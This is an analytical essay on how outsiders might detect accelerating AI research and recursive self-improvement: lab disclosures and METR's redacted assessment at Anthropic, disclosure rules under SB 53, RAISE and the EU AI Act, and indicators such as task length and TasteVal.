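Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a newer model published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives some of the evidence. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. An internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational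 investment.

That explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it from an index score. Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, and a new model scores what the trend predicts for six months later. The developer could have trained it with 3.2 times as much compute as the trend implies, or used an architecture with a compute-equivalent gain of 3.2. To tell which, outsiders would need the scaling curve, including how much compute went into this model and its predecessors.

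The company's public statements have also differed in emphasis. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports a 29 November interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones. This needn't contradict the October finding, because AI could do much of the work behind a steady trend without making it steeper. The situation may also have changed in the meantime.

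Anthropic gave much more information to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes internal metrics on pretraining, the training compute spent in each domain, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that without the unreleased models, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

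But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because confidential details might help rival developers move faster. A steeper scaling curve would fit that description almost perfectly. METR could say when its findings depended heavily on redacted evidence. A group with this kind of access might therefore be able to warn the public that it had seen something important, though it probably couldn't publish the curve's slope.

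### The search for new architectures

Outsiders can also watch hiring and investment, but these are weak evidence, because a company might recruit people to look for better architectures whether or not it had already found one.

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes Discovery Loop, a start-up that plans to use its automated research system to improve its own AI architectures first. Google is providing money and computing power. Investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into Recursive Superintelligence, Richard Socher's start-up for developing AI that improves itself. OpenAI has hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, to lead work on recursive self-improvement. None of these developments is a measured scaling curve.

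People who change jobs take knowledge with them, so a secret architecture might not stay secret for long. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Several doubted that a laboratory could keep its lead by withholding models, because of staff turnover, espionage and parallel discovery. Parallel discovery seems especially likely for an architecture whose advantage appears in experiments that need little compute.

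But most interviewees expected more secrecy. Half of the 20 who gave a clear answer thought companies would keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The usual reasons were that a release would help competitors (12 interviews) and that the company would rather spend scarce compute on its own research (ten interviews). The sample could be unrepresentative, since Field and colleagues had invited 182 people.

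The main argument on the other side was that companies need revenue, which is a good reason to expect them to release models but not to publish scaling curves. A company can sell access to a model without revealing its architecture, and it earns nothing by publishing the experiments that led to it.

### Would the law require disclosure?

An unusually successful experiment isn't a safety incident under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the act's deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but researchers can measure a difference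 in slope with a tiny fraction of that.

SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger. But an employee who reported a steep curve would find it hard to argue that a graph of losses in small models was evidence of such a danger.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making such a signal visible to regulators. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's architecture, size and training compute, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. An official could therefore learn that a company was selling a model with a new design. But the Act doesn't require the developer to compare that design with older ones, and the documentation duty covers models on the market, not earlier research.

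A rule could require developers to report the size of a gain without revealing the architecture behind it. For example, a developer could tell a regulator in confidence that a new design had a compute-equivalent gain of ten at 10^22 operations and that the gain was growing. Even this would be sensitive, because a competitor who learned that such a gain was possible would know it was worth looking for. Still, the rule would be consistent with the interviews, in which researchers disagreed about fixed "red lines" for AI research but almost all favoured some kind of transparency, such as mandatory reporting on how far AI research has been automated.

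### Other things to watch

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) defines an indicator as a variable with enough data to extrapolate a trend that matters for the thing being forecast. Its best example is chess. In a 1995 textbook, Russell and Norvig extrapolated from the ratings of the best programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would surpass the world champion in 1997. Chess ratings were public, and everyone agreed on what it meant to win. It is hard to find an indicator of transformative AI that is nearly as good.

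In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Cremer and Whittlestone instead ask experts which milestones depend on which others and draw the answers as a graph. A milestone that many later ones depend on is a canary, named after the birds that warned miners of bad air. One example is flexible memory, a system's ability to store information in a form it can retrieve and update as it learns more. A canary could give years of warning, but the experts may have the dependencies wrong, and AI could reach the later milestones by another route.

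Sarma and colleagues suggest more concrete triggers. They think forecasters with long timelines should revise their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. They consider the acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and they think the top laboratories are best placed to track it. A laboratory may be reluctant to do so alone, since the results could help its competitors or attract regulation.

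The share of research that AI has automated is also hard to interpret. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, describes a split between observers who see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Google DeepMind's figures fit both views, since AI wrote most of the code but humans still had a part in most of the changes.

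METR's measure of task length is the best-known public indicator. METR records how long tasks take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. One researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that he planned around this length doubling every four months, and guessed that 40-hour tasks were about five doublings away. On that schedule, models would have reached 12-hour tasks around autumn 2026.

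AI models seem to have reached a 12-hour time horizon about half a year earlier than Cotra expected. In January, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, she guessed that it would be 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a central estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the 95% range is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress.

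Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress stayed exponential on some abilities, but judgement lagged behind coding. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who looked only at coding tasks could therefore overestimate how close AI is to running a research programme.

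*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tests one part of that judgement, the choice of experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designs experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model draws conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The result is hard to reconcile with METR's finding about AI-designed evaluations unless research judgement consists of several skills that improve at different rates. Choosing the next experiment for a given goal may be easier than deciding what is worth measuring.

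The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed named more varied milestones. Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews, followed by demonstrations such as AI training a model on its own, in five. A large rise in researchers' productivity came up in three interviews, and one participant suggested a tenfold rise. Two people said they would watch for companies keeping their best models internal.

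| Indicator | Likely lead time | Clarity | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper scaling curve | Nine months to 13 years in the earlier examples | Clear about loss if the comparison is fair, much less clear about capability | The developer, and others once the architecture is public |
| Canaries | Possibly years | Low, because experts have to judge when AI has reached each one | Anyone who can test the model |
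| Task length | Months to years, by extending the trend | Good for tasks with checkable answers, with wide error bars on the longest tasks | METR for models it can test, and the public through its results |
| Choice of experiments (*TasteVal*) | Probably months | Good, but based on eight tasks | Testers with access to the model |
| Share of AI research automated | Short | Low, because observers disagree about what it means | Mainly the developers |
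| Best models kept internal | Short | Low, because a company may have other reasons | Staff, and outsiders if someone tells them |

All the lead times except the first are rough judgements. The first comes from the earlier calculation of how much warning a steeper curve would give.

### Which signs would come first?

If people invent the new architecture, its steeper curve should appear before any resulting change in task length or research skill. The developer would see the curve in small runs, then train a large model, improve it with reinforcement learning and perhaps use it internally for a while. METR and other outsiders could usually measure the model's abilities only after that. If the developer kept the curve secret, the first sign outsiders saw might be a break in the task-length trend.

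Even a big break could be hard to recognise. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and a new architecture brings a sudden tenfold gain, putting the next model a year ahead of the trend. If task length doubles every four months, that model could handle tasks eight times as long as expected. But if the expected and actual results both had error bars as wide as those for Opus 4.6, the two ranges would still overlap. METR's longer tasks should help, at least until models can do most of those too.

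The order reverses if AI invents the architecture. AI would first have to become good at choosing and running experiments, so *TasteVal* scores and measures of research acceleration would rise before anyone could plot a steeper curve. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that a convincing milestone would be AI finding a way to make pretraining significantly more efficient, and expected this within one or two years. A steeper curve would then be evidence that AI had reached that milestone. It would also be a sign of further progress to come, but other signs would already be visible. Discovery Loop is trying to make this happen, and METR's findings at Anthropic make it seem more likely than it would have a year ago.

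Whether a steeper scaling curve appears before a canary depends on the ability the canary tests. An architecture with a more flexible memory might show better recall in small models at about the same time as its steeper curve, or earlier, because average loss gives so little weight to information from far back in a text. If the better recall appeared first, a direct test of memory would be the earlier sign.

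Some advances would move the other indicators without changing the curve. Scaling up an ordinary transformer or improving its reinforcement learning can let it complete longer tasks while its loss stays on the expected curve. Forecasters therefore couldn't infer that someone had found a steeper curve just because task length rose faster than expected, or that progress would stay on trend because they had seen no new curve.
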